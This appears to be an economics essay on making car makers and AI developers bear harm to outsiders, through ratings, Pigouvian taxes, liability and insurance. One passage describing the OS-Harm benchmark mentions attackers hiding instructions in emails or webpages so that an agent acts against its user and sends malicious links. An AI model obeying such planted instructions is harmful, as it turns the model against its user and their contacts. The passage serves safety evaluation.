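A car that seldom crashes might still have to endanger either its passenger or people outside. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys that asked 1,928 Americans about such choices. In a typical scenario, a self-driving car can either hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger.

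They were less keen to own such a car. In a later survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more lives. In another survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 if the government required such sacrifices and 59 if it didn't.

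These answers point to demand for harm shifting. Most people want other people's cars to minimise deaths, but a manufacturer competing for their money would do better to protect the passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warned that regulation could backfire by delaying a technology that makes roads safer overall. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and a rule requiring them to sacrifice passengers to save more people would prevent five more. If the rule deterred 1% of users, it would lead to ten deaths and prevent about five.

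But the participants weren't buying anything, and in the scenarios somebody was certain to die. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020) argues that such situations are very unlikely on real roads, and that a car would struggle to recognise one or to control what happened next. The IIHS data fit this criticism. Waymo's car was standing still in 28 of its 64 crashes and was the striking vehicle in only 11. But none of the 64 was fatal, so the sample is far too small to show how often a real dilemma might arise.

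A less dramatic version of the conflict is much more common. In a 2019 paper, *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compare self-driving software to bull bars, the metal frames that protect a vehicle's front and injure pedestrians. When a car passes between a cyclist and a truck, moving a little towards the truck makes the cyclist safer and the passenger slightly less safe. Over millions of passes, the chosen distance affects how many cyclists and passengers are hurt, even though no single pass involves a decision about who should die. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving sided with outsiders in 2017, writing that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

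A cyclist would find it hard to notice software that always favoured the passenger by a few centimetres, but researchers could measure the bias by recording how much room cars leave on each side.

### Ratings that count people outside the car

Ratings can give a manufacturer a reason to protect people who will never buy its cars. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-testing programme, fires dummy heads and legs at the front of a car to estimate how badly it would injure a pedestrian. At first it published the result as a separate rating, which buyers could ignore. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of the overall star rating and required a minimum score in each area for five stars. A manufacturer that wanted five stars to attract safety-conscious families then had to protect pedestrians too. Including pedestrian protection goes further than making ratings weight-neutral, which only avoids rewarding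 a car for being heavy.

The scores do seem to track real injuries. Pastor (2013) compared them with German police records and found that a pedestrian hit by a car scoring 22 points was 35% less likely to die than one hit by a car scoring 5 (0.37% versus 0.58%). The risk of serious injury was 16% lower. Strandroth and colleagues (2011) also found less severe injuries with better-scoring cars in Sweden, but only on roads with speed limits up to 50 kilometres an hour. Cars with better scores may also differ in other ways, such as their age or brakes, so the features tested may not explain the whole difference in injuries.

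The American government's five-star ratings have long covered only the safety of a vehicle's occupants. In 2024 the federal road-safety regulator decided to add tests of automatic braking for pedestrians and to identify vehicles whose front ends meet a pedestrian-protection standard. It planned to start with 2026 models but in 2025 postponed the changes to 2027 models. A pass on the front-end standard is reported separately and doesn't affect the stars, so it gives manufacturers less incentive to protect pedestrians than Euro NCAP's combined rating does.

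IIHS has gone further with its own awards. Its researcher Jessica Cicchino (2022) found that automatic brakes with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but had no benefit on unlit roads at night. IIHS then began testing the brakes in the dark, and in 2023 it made the night test count towards its awards. Duong and Scott estimate that an award raises sales by about 11%, which would give a manufacturer a reason to respond even if its customers never think about pedestrians.

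### Separate scores for AI systems

Most AI safety tests sort results by the kind of harm rather than by who would suffer it. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on twelve hazards. Its overall grade combines hazards that mainly endanger the person using the chatbot, such as self-harm and bad specialist advice, with hazards that mainly endanger someone else, such as defamation and violent crime.

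*OS-Harm* (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating them. It tests computer-operating AI agents on 150 tasks, divided equally among three categories. In the first, the user asks for something harmful, such as help with harassment or disinformation, so the likely victims are outsiders. In the second, an attacker hides instructions in an email or webpage to make the agent act against its user. The third covers harmful mistakes during ordinary work, which could hurt users or outsiders. Comparing the first two scores gives only a rough idea of whether a developer has protected its customers better than other people, because the categories are based on who causes the harm, not who suffers it. For example, a hijacked agent may also send malicious links to its user's contacts.

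Waymo's crash data distinguish the victims more clearly, with separate counts for pedestrians and cyclists. A similar test for AI agents could record every loss in a simulated task and whether the user or someone else bore it.

How a rating combines those scores would matter as much as measuring them. Suppose one agent scores 95 for protecting customers and 40 for protecting outsiders, while another scores 70 and 65. Both average 67.5, but a buyer who sees the separate scores and cares only about their own safety will choose the first. If the top rating required at least 60 on each score, much as Euro NCAP sets minimums for cars, only the second agent would earn it. The first developer would then have to protect outsiders better to win customers who look for the top rating.

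## Taxing the harm to others

A safety rating influences a developer only if customers look at it. A tax also affects buyers who never think about harm to others, but the government needs a reasonable estimate of that harm before it can set the rate. Researchers have such an estimate for vehicles.

### From crash records to a tax on gasoline

Anderson and Auffhammer estimate the harm at $136 billion a year. They divide this by the roughly 140 billion gallons of gasoline Americans used in 2005 to express it as a tax of $0.97 a gallon. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon buys 480 gallons and would pay about $466 in tax.

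The rate depends heavily on which deaths it covers. In the 2011 version of the study, which has a slightly higher total, the weight that vehicles gained after 1989 justifies a tax of 27 cents a gallon. Counting all weight above that of the lightest mass-produced car raises the tax to 73 cents, and including the deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists raises it to $1.08. Any of these taxes would be in addition to what drivers should pay for pollution and congestion.

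Dividing a total by the number of gallons gives an average, whereas a Pigouvian tax should equal the harm from one more unit. Anderson and Auffhammer therefore also calculate a tax on mileage that varies with weight:

cents per mile = 1.65 + 2.1 × (pounds above 1,850)/1,000

The 1.65 cents is the cost of deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and is the same for every vehicle. The 2.1 cents comes from the crash estimates. An extra 1,000 pounds adds 0.11 percentage points to the chance of a death in the other vehicle, about 3.65% of vehicles are in a multi-vehicle collision each year, and each death is valued at $5.8 million. Multiplying these gives $233 a year, or 2.1 cents a mile over 11,000 miles. A 3,616-pound vehicle would pay about 5.4 cents a mile.

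Anderson and Auffhammer compared this weight tax with the $1.08 fuel tax for 8,201 combinations of model and year. The two taxes were within 1 cent a mile of each other for 62% of the combinations, and within 2 cents for 95%. A difference of 1 cent a mile comes to $110 a year. The fuel tax favours heavy cars that use little fuel for their size, such as a diesel Mercedes E320, while the weight tax favours light cars that use a lot, such as the Ford GT sports car. Anderson and Auffhammer conclude that a fuel tax could correct most of the problem without recording every vehicle's mileage.

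The fuel tax gives buyers less incentive to choose lighter vehicles than the weight tax does. In the study's data, an extra 1,000 pounds lowers fuel economy by 4.5 miles per gallon. For a vehicle near the average, each extra 1,000 pounds therefore raises the fuel tax by 1.1 to 1.5 cents a mile, depending on whether the 4.5 refers to official ratings or real driving, compared with 2.1 cents for the weight tax. A buyer can also avoid much of the fuel tax by choosing a more efficient engine, which doesn't protect people in the other car.

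The table applies both taxes to 12,000 miles of driving. The first vehicle has the average weight and fuel economy in the study, and the other two are invented.

| Vehicle | Fuel tax at $1.08 a gallon | Mileage tax based on weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline, 3,616 pounds, 17.8 miles per gallon | $730 | $650 |
| Hybrid, 3,616 pounds, 40 miles per gallon | $320 | $650 |
| Electric, 5,000 pounds | $0 | $1,000 |

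A fuel tax that roughly matched the harm in 2005 would match it less well every year as engines improved and more people bought electric cars. The mileage tax does not have this problem, but it ignores front-end height, which matters more to pedestrians than weight does, and it charges a careful driver as much as a drunk one. It also charges the same for each additional pound, while the IIHS figures for newer vehicles suggest that the charge per additional pound should be close to zero for a light car and much higher for a heavy pickup.

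Fuel-economy rules can also discourage heavy vehicles. The American rules at the time worked like a tax of about $200 on a pickup compared with a subcompact car. The $1.08 fuel tax would have cost the pickup's owner over $4,000 more across the vehicle's life.

### How much a proxy can recover

Fuel is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the government taxes in place of the harm. Knittel and Sandler point out that governments often tax proxies because the harm differs across people and firms and may be impossible to tax directly. Jacobsen, Knittel, Sallee and van Benthem (2020) worked out how much such a tax can achieve.

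Suppose four car models do $200, $400, $600 and $800 of harm a year to other people, and that a given tax would deter the same number of buyers for each model. The loss from setting a car's tax wrongly grows with the square of the error, because a larger error changes more people's decisions and increases the loss from each wrong decision. A tax that is wrong by $200 causes four times the loss of one that is wrong by $100.

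| Tax on the four models | Errors, in hundreds of dollars | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 120 |
| $500 on each | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 20 |
| Proxy: $300, $300, $700, $700 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Exact harm | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The exact tax would eliminate the loss of 20 that remains under the flat tax, and a tax on the proxy eliminates 16 of it, or 80%. This share is R², a statistical measure of how well one quantity predicts another. An early version of *Sufficient Statistics for Imperfect Externality-Correcting Policies*, by Jacobsen and colleagues, shows that the best tax on a proxy achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the R² from predicting harm with that proxy. A proxy unrelated to harm has an R² of zero, so taxing it does no better than a flat tax. A flat tax can still be worthwhile, and in this example it eliminates 100 of the 120 lost with no tax.

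By a rough calculation from Anderson and Auffhammer's figures, the fuel tax achieves about 60% of the improvement that the weight tax would make over a flat charge per mile. The weight tax has a standard deviation of 1.6 cents a mile across vehicle models. If 95% of the differences between the two taxes are below 2 cents, the fuel tax is typically wrong by about 1 cent, and the share is about 1 − (1/1.6)². This calculation counts rare and popular models equally and assumes the weight tax measures the harm perfectly.

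Other proxies, such as fuel-economy standards, do worse. These standards apply when a car is sold, but a car that lasts 200,000 miles burns twice as much fuel as a similar one scrapped after 100,000. According to *Sufficient Statistics*, policies that don't account for how long vehicles last achieve only about a quarter to a third of the gain of policies that do.

Taxing several proxies for emissions can work slightly better than taxing one. Fullerton and West matched 1,261 people and their cars to emissions data from California. Compared with no tax, a gasoline tax alone achieved 62% of the gain from an ideal tax on emissions, while combined taxes on gasoline, engine size and vehicle age achieved 71%.

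### France's weight tax

France charges buyers a tax based on a car's weight when they first register it in the country. The tax is meant to encourage them to choose lighter vehicles, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The 2025 budget law lowered the weight threshold from 1,600 to 1,500 kilograms from January 1, 2026. Another amendment proposed delaying the change by another year and making up the lost revenue with a tobacco tax, but the lower threshold took effect.

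The rate rises from €10 to €30 for each kilogram above the threshold, as Laura (2026) explains on the blog of the parking company Seety. A 1,600-kilogram car incurred no weight tax in 2025 but now costs about €1,000 more to register. Plug-in hybrids can get an allowance of 200 kilograms, and families with at least three children get 200 kilograms per child.

The American estimates provide a rough check on these rates. At 2.1 cents a mile per 1,000 pounds, each extra kilogram does about $7 of harm over 150,000 miles of driving. The lowest French rate is somewhat higher, but France has different roads and traffic, and the tax may also serve environmental goals that justify a higher rate.

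The tax is the same however far the owner drives, a weakness that *Sufficient Statistics* also identifies in fuel-economy standards. It also exempts cars that run only on electricity. The Connexion's *What is the malus tax for cars in France?* reports that the government planned to change their treatment but has withdrawn the plan for now. A buyer can therefore avoid the tax by switching from a heavy gasoline SUV to an even heavier electric one, which may be good for the climate but makes a collision worse for everyone else.

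Researchers could use the new threshold to evaluate the tax. Cars between 1,500 and 1,600 kilograms became taxable in January 2026, while those just below 1,500 did not. If sales of the heavier group fell relative to sales of the lighter group, the tax probably changed what people bought. Researchers would need to check whether manufacturers had trimmed a few kilograms to get under the threshold, and whether buyers had rushed to register cars in December. An effect on deaths would take much longer to detect, because most cars on the road were registered before the change.

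### What a government could tax in AI

Interest in taxing AI has grown quickly. Virginia's legislature approved a tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in America, according to Faivre and Cen. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, paid for by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection.

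These proposals mainly raise money or share out the gains from AI, and a tax can do both without making any product safer. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, also focus on revenue, asking how governments could pay for public services if AI replaced much of the human labour they now tax. They explicitly leave externalities aside.

One of Korinek and Lockwood's options is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and produce. They would charge it only to final consumers, like a value-added tax, because taxing what businesses use to make other products would push those businesses towards less efficient ways of working. For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing computing power, which is a form of capital, until AI systems themselves control a large share of the economy's resources.

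A tax meant to reduce harm would need different exemptions from the token tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Their tax would exempt businesses, including the shops that wrongly accuse customers of theft and the sellers who use AI to write misleading pitches, but would apply to a student using a chatbot for homework.

Faivre and Cen compare several things a government could tax. A token tax would not cover the training of new models, and companies could avoid it by running AI systems themselves. A tax on purchases of computing power would also cover training, but a large developer could avoid it by building its own data centres. A tax on the electricity and water that data centres use would cover almost everything, although a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. The table also includes taxes on deployments and on measured harm.

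| What the government taxes | What harm it reflects | How a company could avoid the tax | Does a safer product pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Some electricity and water use | Run models in-house | No |
| Purchased computing power | Electricity and water use, including for training | Build its own data centres | No |
| Data centres' electricity and water | Strain on local supplies | Move the data centres | No |
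| Deployments in high-risk uses | Differences between kinds of use | Relabel the use | Only if it moves to a less risky use |
| Profits | None directly | Move profits abroad | No |
| Measured harm | The harm itself | Hide incidents | Yes |

Faivre and Cen don't choose a single best tax. They argue that a tax meant to change behaviour should be as close as possible to the harmful activity, while one meant to raise money can apply to profits or revenue. They also note that taxes have a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass tax legislation by a simple majority, while other bills often need a supermajority in the Senate.

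### Two agents that use the same number of tokens

Suppose two developers sell AI agents that use 100,000 tokens per task. The careful agent does an average of 10 cents of harm to outsiders per task, and the careless one does $1. Users run a million tasks a month on each agent, and every 10 cents added to an agent's price per task reduces its monthly total by 40,000 tasks. For simplicity, no users switch between the two agents.

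The average harm is 55 cents a task, so the government sets a tax of that amount, or $5.50 per million tokens. Use of both agents falls by 22%. The tax is more than five times the harm the careful agent does, but only slightly more than half the harm the careless one does.

The careless agent's developer could add checks that cost 20 cents a task and reduce the harm to 10 cents. Under the token tax, the checks would not lower the developer's tax, and if they used 10% more tokens, they would raise it by 5.5 cents a task. Under a tax on expected harm, the same checks would lower the developer's tax by 90 cents a task.

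In the table, the total gain is the benefit to users and developers plus tax revenue, minus the harm to outsiders.

| Policy | Tasks on careful agent | Tasks on careless agent | Harm to outsiders | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Token tax | 780,000 | 780,000 | $858,000 | $1,521,000 |
| Harm tax, no checks added | 960,000 | 600,000 | $696,000 | $1,602,000 |
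| Harm tax, checks added | 960,000 | 880,000 | $184,000 | $2,120,000 |

The token tax is better than no tax here because it discourages some harmful tasks. But a tax on harm achieves about six times as much, mostly by making the careless agent safer rather than by reducing its use. If users could switch between agents, the harm tax would do even better, while the token tax would give them no reason to switch because it raises both prices equally.

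Where harm is hard to measure, a government could set a lower tax on agents that pass a safety test. In this example, a discount of more than 20 cents a task would pay for the checks. Faivre and Cen discuss such exemptions and warn that companies may learn to pass the test without reducing the risk. The test would also need a separate score for harm to outsiders.

### Harms that are difficult to price

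Researchers could estimate the harm from vehicle weight because collisions are common, but there is no such record for rare AI disasters. If a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, the correct tax is $100,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the correct tax is $10 million a year. Five years without a disaster would hardly help the government tell these two risks apart, because the chance of five such years is over 99% in both cases. For a harm that nobody has thought of yet, the government would have no estimate to base a tax on.

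When the harm comes from an attacker, the correct tax also depends on what else the attacker could have used. Suppose criminals use a model for 100 attacks that each do $1,000 of damage. If they could have carried out 90 of them with a free model from abroad, the taxed model adds $10,000 of harm, not $100,000. Taxing its developer for the full amount would discourage useful work and prevent few attacks. The government would have to estimate what criminals would have done without the model, and that estimate would change each time someone released a new model.

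The harm also depends on how well potential victims protect themselves. An attack might cost a company $1,000 if it has not updated its software and $50 if it has. When updating is cheap, the company should do it, and bearing the loss gives it a reason to. A Pigouvian tax preserves that reason because the revenue goes to the government rather than to victims. If the government used the revenue to repay every victim in full, companies would have less reason to update. However, the tax rate would need to change as defences improved, and victims who had taken every reasonable precaution might still receive nothing.

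Some AI products both help and harm outsiders. If a tool for finding software flaws does $1 of harm per scan by helping attackers, but also prevents $1.40 of harm by getting shared software repaired, the government should subsidise each scan by 40 cents. A tax that counted only the harm would reduce scanning, even though scanning makes outsiders safer overall. The benefit is spread among people who may never hear of the tool, so it could be even harder to measure than the harm.

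A developer can also move to avoid a tax. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, discuss a proposal to tax data centres' electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. They object that it would penalise clean-energy data centres and encourage companies to relocate. If a data centre moves, nearby residents no longer have to share their water and electricity with it, but an agent running on foreign servers can still send them scam emails. A tax on AI services where customers use them is harder to escape, though criminals who use foreign services would still pay nothing.

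A tax may be the wrong remedy for some harms, even if the government could calculate the right amount. Faivre and Cen give privacy and discrimination as examples. A tax on discriminatory decisions would imply that a company may discriminate as long as it pays. More generally, companies may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before. That may be acceptable when the harm is reversible and the tax is set correctly, because the activity is then worth more than the harm it does. It is much harder to accept when the harm is permanent.

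### Going slowly while the harms are unknown

If a government can't yet estimate the harm, it may do better to slow the technology until it can. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might also do serious damage, with society learning about the danger over time. They find that adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose if it proves dangerous.

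An invented example shows why waiting can be worthwhile. A technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for two years, but it has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause 80 in harm in the first year and everyone would then stop using it. Adopting it now brings 10 in the first year and an expected 8 in the second, minus 16 in expected harm, for a total of 2. If a year of laboratory research could reveal the danger, waiting would be worth 8, because society would adopt the technology only if it was safe.

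A developer that paid for the expected harm would also prefer to wait, unless it feared losing its customers to a rival in the meantime.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that uniform rules across sectors are generally not enough. Suppose AI is worth 10 in customer service and does 2 of expected harm there, while in another sector it is worth 12 and does 20 of expected harm. A uniform tax of 11, the average harm, would keep AI out of customer service, where it is useful, and allow it in the other sector, where its harm exceeds its value. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively conclude that a tax on machine learning, combined with restrictions in particular sectors, could produce the best results.

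The case for waiting assumes that society can learn about the danger without using the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that if people learn about harms mainly through real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation and disruption to education among the harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

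In the invented example, society would then learn nothing from waiting a year. Adopting now would be worth 2, while adopting a year later would bring a net loss of 6 on average. Society could also let a tenth of the users try the technology in the first year. They would gain 1 and face expected harm of 1.6. If the trial revealed whether the technology was dangerous, the second year would be worth 8, for a net total of 7.4. This is nearly as good as laboratory research and much better than adopting the technology everywhere at once.

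A small trial works only if the harm shows up at that scale and is small enough to bear. A trial could quickly show that an agent sends unwanted complaints, but would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 100,000 uses. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for frequent, reversible harms, while the case for waiting is stronger for rare and permanent ones. Either way, outsiders should have some say, because a trial may put them at risk to produce information that benefits everybody.

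### When a limit works better than a price

A government can also limit an activity directly. In a 1974 paper, *Prices vs. Quantities*, the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches for cases where the government is unsure how much the activity is worth to the people who do it.

In the worked example of a buyer choosing protection, where each unit does 3 of harm to others, a limit of 5 units would have the same effect as the tax of 3. But suppose each unit is worth 2 more to the buyer than the government expected. With the tax, the buyer chooses 7 units, which is efficient because each unit still does 3 of harm. With the limit, the buyer stays at 5 units, which wastes 2 in value.

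Now suppose the first 4 units do no harm, but the harm from an additional unit then rises steeply, reaching 3 at 5 units and 9 at 7. The unexpected demand raises the efficient level only to 5.5. The limit of 5 is slightly too strict and wastes 0.5, but the tax lets the buyer go to 7, which wastes 4.5. Weitzman showed that, in general, a limit works better when the harm from an additional unit rises faster than its value to buyers falls, and a tax works better when the reverse is true.

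For AI, the better choice may therefore depend on the harm. If each unwanted AI-written message wastes a minute of somebody's time, the thousandth does about as much harm as the first, which favours a tax. A limit makes more sense for reports of possible flaws in open-source software, because the volunteers who maintain it can handle only so many, and each one beyond that may delay an urgent repair.

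Bornstein and Bedi propose a tradable limit on the computation that companies use for AI. In the systems they draw on, each company receives allowances based on its past use or on an efficiency standard, and can sell any it doesn't need. Free allowances give companies less reason to move abroad than a tax would. A limit on computation suits Bornstein and Bedi's aims of reducing emissions and helping smaller companies, but it would do less for other kinds of harm. In the example of the two agents, a limit of 156 billion tokens a month would produce the same result as the token tax, and the careless developer would still have no reason to add checks.

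Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit, which a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety issues within a set period. This rewards safety. If the deposit is $10 million and better testing would reduce the chance of an incident from 10% to 1%, the developer would spend up to $900,000 on the testing. But if an incident would do $100 million of harm, the testing is worth up to $9 million to society, so the deposit would need to be ten times as large. A developer that could lose its deposit would also have a reason to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else noticed.

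## Liability, insurance and mandatory testing

Taxes and deposits require a government to put a price on harm before it happens. Under liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, a court sets the price afterwards, when it can see the damage. Liability still affects what a developer does beforehand. If a product has a 1% chance of doing $100 million of harm and the developer would have to pay for all of it, the risk costs the developer $1 million on average. The developer will therefore buy any safeguard that removes the risk for less. The government doesn't need to estimate the 1%, because the developer does, and it usually knows its own product best.

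### Strangers and customers in court

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that liability to customers is hard to justify for many widely sold products, because firms already lose sales when their products hurt buyers, regulators already set safety standards, and insurance already compensates many victims. Studies of several such products found no measurable gain in safety from liability. Lawsuits are also expensive. The two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

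Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas make people ill, but probably not if its delivery cars hit pedestrians. They add that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. Exxon's sales did not collapse, but revenue also depends on the price of oil, so this is weak evidence of how motorists reacted. Liability also makes prices reflect the risk to strangers. People who know that a parlour's pizzas are risky will avoid them at any price, but they have no such reason to avoid a parlour with reckless drivers unless liability makes its pizzas more expensive.

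An invented example shows why legal costs matter less when the victims are outsiders rather than customers. Suppose an AI product would do $20 million of harm, and $3 million of precautions would cut that to $4 million. If the victims are outsiders, the developer has no reason to take the precautions unless it is liable. With liability, it takes them, victims receive $4 million, and the two sides spend another $4 million on lawyers, so the total cost falls from $20 million to $11 million. If the victims are customers, the fear of losing them may already have led the developer to take the precautions. In that case, liability raises the total cost from $7 million to $11 million.

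Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell propose to abolish a whole body of law on scant evidence, and that they trust markets and regulators too much. Goldberg and Zipursky also object that the argument omits the basic principle that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable. Polinsky and Shavell do set fairness aside and count only costs and benefits. They defended their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

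This dispute is about customers, so someone who accepts everything Polinsky and Shavell say about them still has reason to want AI developers to be liable to outsiders. Goldberg and Zipursky's doubts about markets suggest that customers may need protection too, at least from risks they can't see. For example, most people in Zou's survey didn't know whether their AI assistant trained on their conversations.

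Liability protects victims less when they can't tell who harmed them. If only one victim in four can trace a scam email to the AI system that wrote it, the developer pays for a quarter of the harm. A court could correct this by ordering the developer to pay four times the damage in each successful case, but it would have to know how many victims never sued.

### Why liability did little about heavy vehicles

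Liability could in principle have discouraged heavy vehicles without a new tax. If drivers had to pay for the deaths they caused in other cars, insurers would charge more to cover a heavy pickup than a small car, and buyers would take the difference into account.

Anderson and Auffhammer explain why this did not happen in the United States. Drivers are liable only if they fail to take reasonable care, and a careful driver of a heavy pickup can still kill someone in another car. Even a negligent driver can rarely pay for a death. The government valued a life at $5.8 million at the time, but only 7% of American families had a net worth above $1 million in 2001.

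Compulsory insurance did not fill the gap. 44 states set the minimum cover at $25,000 or less for each person injured, which is at most about 0.4% of $5.8 million, and Florida and New Hampshire required no injury cover at all. Some drivers illegally had no insurance, and even those who bought more than the minimum rarely had more than several hundred thousand dollars of cover.

Such low limits almost eliminate the incentive to choose a lighter car. Anderson and Auffhammer estimate that the extra weight of an average vehicle costs other people about $411 a year per driver. If each death costs an insurer only $25,000, that weight raises the insurer's expected payments by less than $2 a year per driver, even if its customers are always at fault. This fits White's conclusion that no existing traffic law or institution forced drivers of heavy vehicles to consider the harm they did to others.

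Liability probably worked better for injuries. One estimate put the cost of an incapacitating injury at $214,000, which many drivers' policies could plausibly cover. Anderson and Auffhammer left injuries out of their total because they could not tell how much of that cost drivers were already paying.

### When the harm is larger than the company

AI developers have far more money than drivers, but their products could also do far more harm. A person or firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could order, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled accidents in which the people who might cause harm have fewer assets than the harm would cost, and pointed out that firms can be in this position as well as individuals.

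Suppose a developer worth $50 billion sells a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. If a safeguard that removes the risk costs $200 million a year, society would gain from it, but the developer won't buy it.

The developer also has little reason to make a disaster smaller. Limiting the damage from $500 billion to $60 billion would spare other people $440 billion, but the developer would be bankrupt either way. A company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. A tax set in advance avoids this problem, because a company worth $50 billion can afford $500 million a year. To set the tax, however, the government would need to know the odds of a disaster.

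### What insurers can and can't do

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two ways to make judgment-proof companies, which own too little to pay for the harm they might cause, more careful. A government can require companies to hold a minimum level of assets before they do anything risky, or to buy liability insurance. An asset minimum gives companies more to lose, but it also keeps out some small firms whose products would do more good than harm.

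Whether insurance helps depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets could do $10 billion of harm. The chance of this is 1% a year if the developer is careless and 0.1% if it is careful, and being careful costs $40 million a year. Care reduces the expected harm by $90 million a year, so it is worth the cost. The table shows how much of that $90 million the developer saves.

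| Arrangement | What the developer saves each year by being careful |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $9 million |
| Full compulsory insurance, and the insurer can check for care | $90 million |
| Full compulsory insurance, and the insurer can't check | $0 |

Without insurance, the developer risks only its own $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $40 million on care that cuts its expected losses by $9 million. An insurer that can check how careful the developer is will charge it $100 million if it is careless and $10 million if it is careful, which makes care worthwhile. An insurer that can't check must charge the same price either way. The developer then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because it no longer risks its own money.

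This danger is greater with liability insurance than with insurance against one's own injuries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that people with generous health insurance still don't want to be hurt, so they have some reason to take care. A developer with generous liability insurance has no comparable reason to avoid hurting a stranger. The paper also notes that insurers can only reinforce the liability that the law creates. If a developer never has to pay for harm from scam emails its model writes, its insurer has no reason to ask how the developer prevents them.

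Insurers may be unwilling or unable to provide enough cover for the largest disasters. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites nuclear power as a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed limit. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. A similar pool of AI developers could cover more than any single company, but victims would still depend on the government for losses above the limit.

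### When a customer does the harm

The person who causes harm with AI is often the developer's customer. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2003) ask who should pay when a customer uses a product and harms someone else. Their examples include guns, pesticides, and lawnmowers that fling stones at passers-by.

Hay and Spier conclude that if customers can afford the damages for harm to other people, only the customers should pay. They will then use the product carefully, and they will pay the manufacturer for features that protect others because those features reduce their own legal bills. Competition will then lead manufacturers to offer those features.

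Customers who can't pay for the harm they cause will prefer cheap and dangerous products. In this case, Hay and Spier favour making the customer pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. If a customer with $10,000 does $100,000 of harm, the manufacturer pays $90,000. Manufacturers then have a reason to design safer products, and their prices rise to reflect the remaining harm, although customers still take too little care.

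This rule can backfire if some customers are much more dangerous than others. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make, and no customer can pay damages. Of every 100 buyers, 99 do no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other does $300 of harm and values the product at $310.01. If manufacturers aren't liable, competition keeps the price at $10 and everyone buys. After subtracting production costs and harm, the total gain is $296.02.

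If manufacturers are liable, they have to add $3 to the price to cover the average harm. At $13, the 99 harmless customers stop buying. Only the dangerous customer is left, so the price rises to $310 and the total gain falls to one cent. Liability works better when dangerous customers stop buying first as the price rises.

Differences in wealth cause a similar problem. Suppose every customer has a one in three chance of doing $12 of harm, which is $4 on average, and half of them can't pay. Manufacturers add $2 to the price to cover damages for the half who can't. A customer who can pay then pays $6 on average, $4 for their own harm and $2 for other people's.

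In the example of the 100 buyers, the problem is that manufacturers can't tell who is dangerous. A gun manufacturer has little control over a gun once it is sold, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can look for fraud and close accounts. Liability would give the developer a reason to get better at this, which could spare honest customers a higher price but might reduce their privacy. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has little control over it afterward, much like the gun manufacturer.

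When Hay and Spier wrote, American courts had mostly refused to hold manufacturers responsible for what customers did to other people. Victims had a better chance of winning if the product itself malfunctioned, as when a car's brakes fail and the car hits a pedestrian.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

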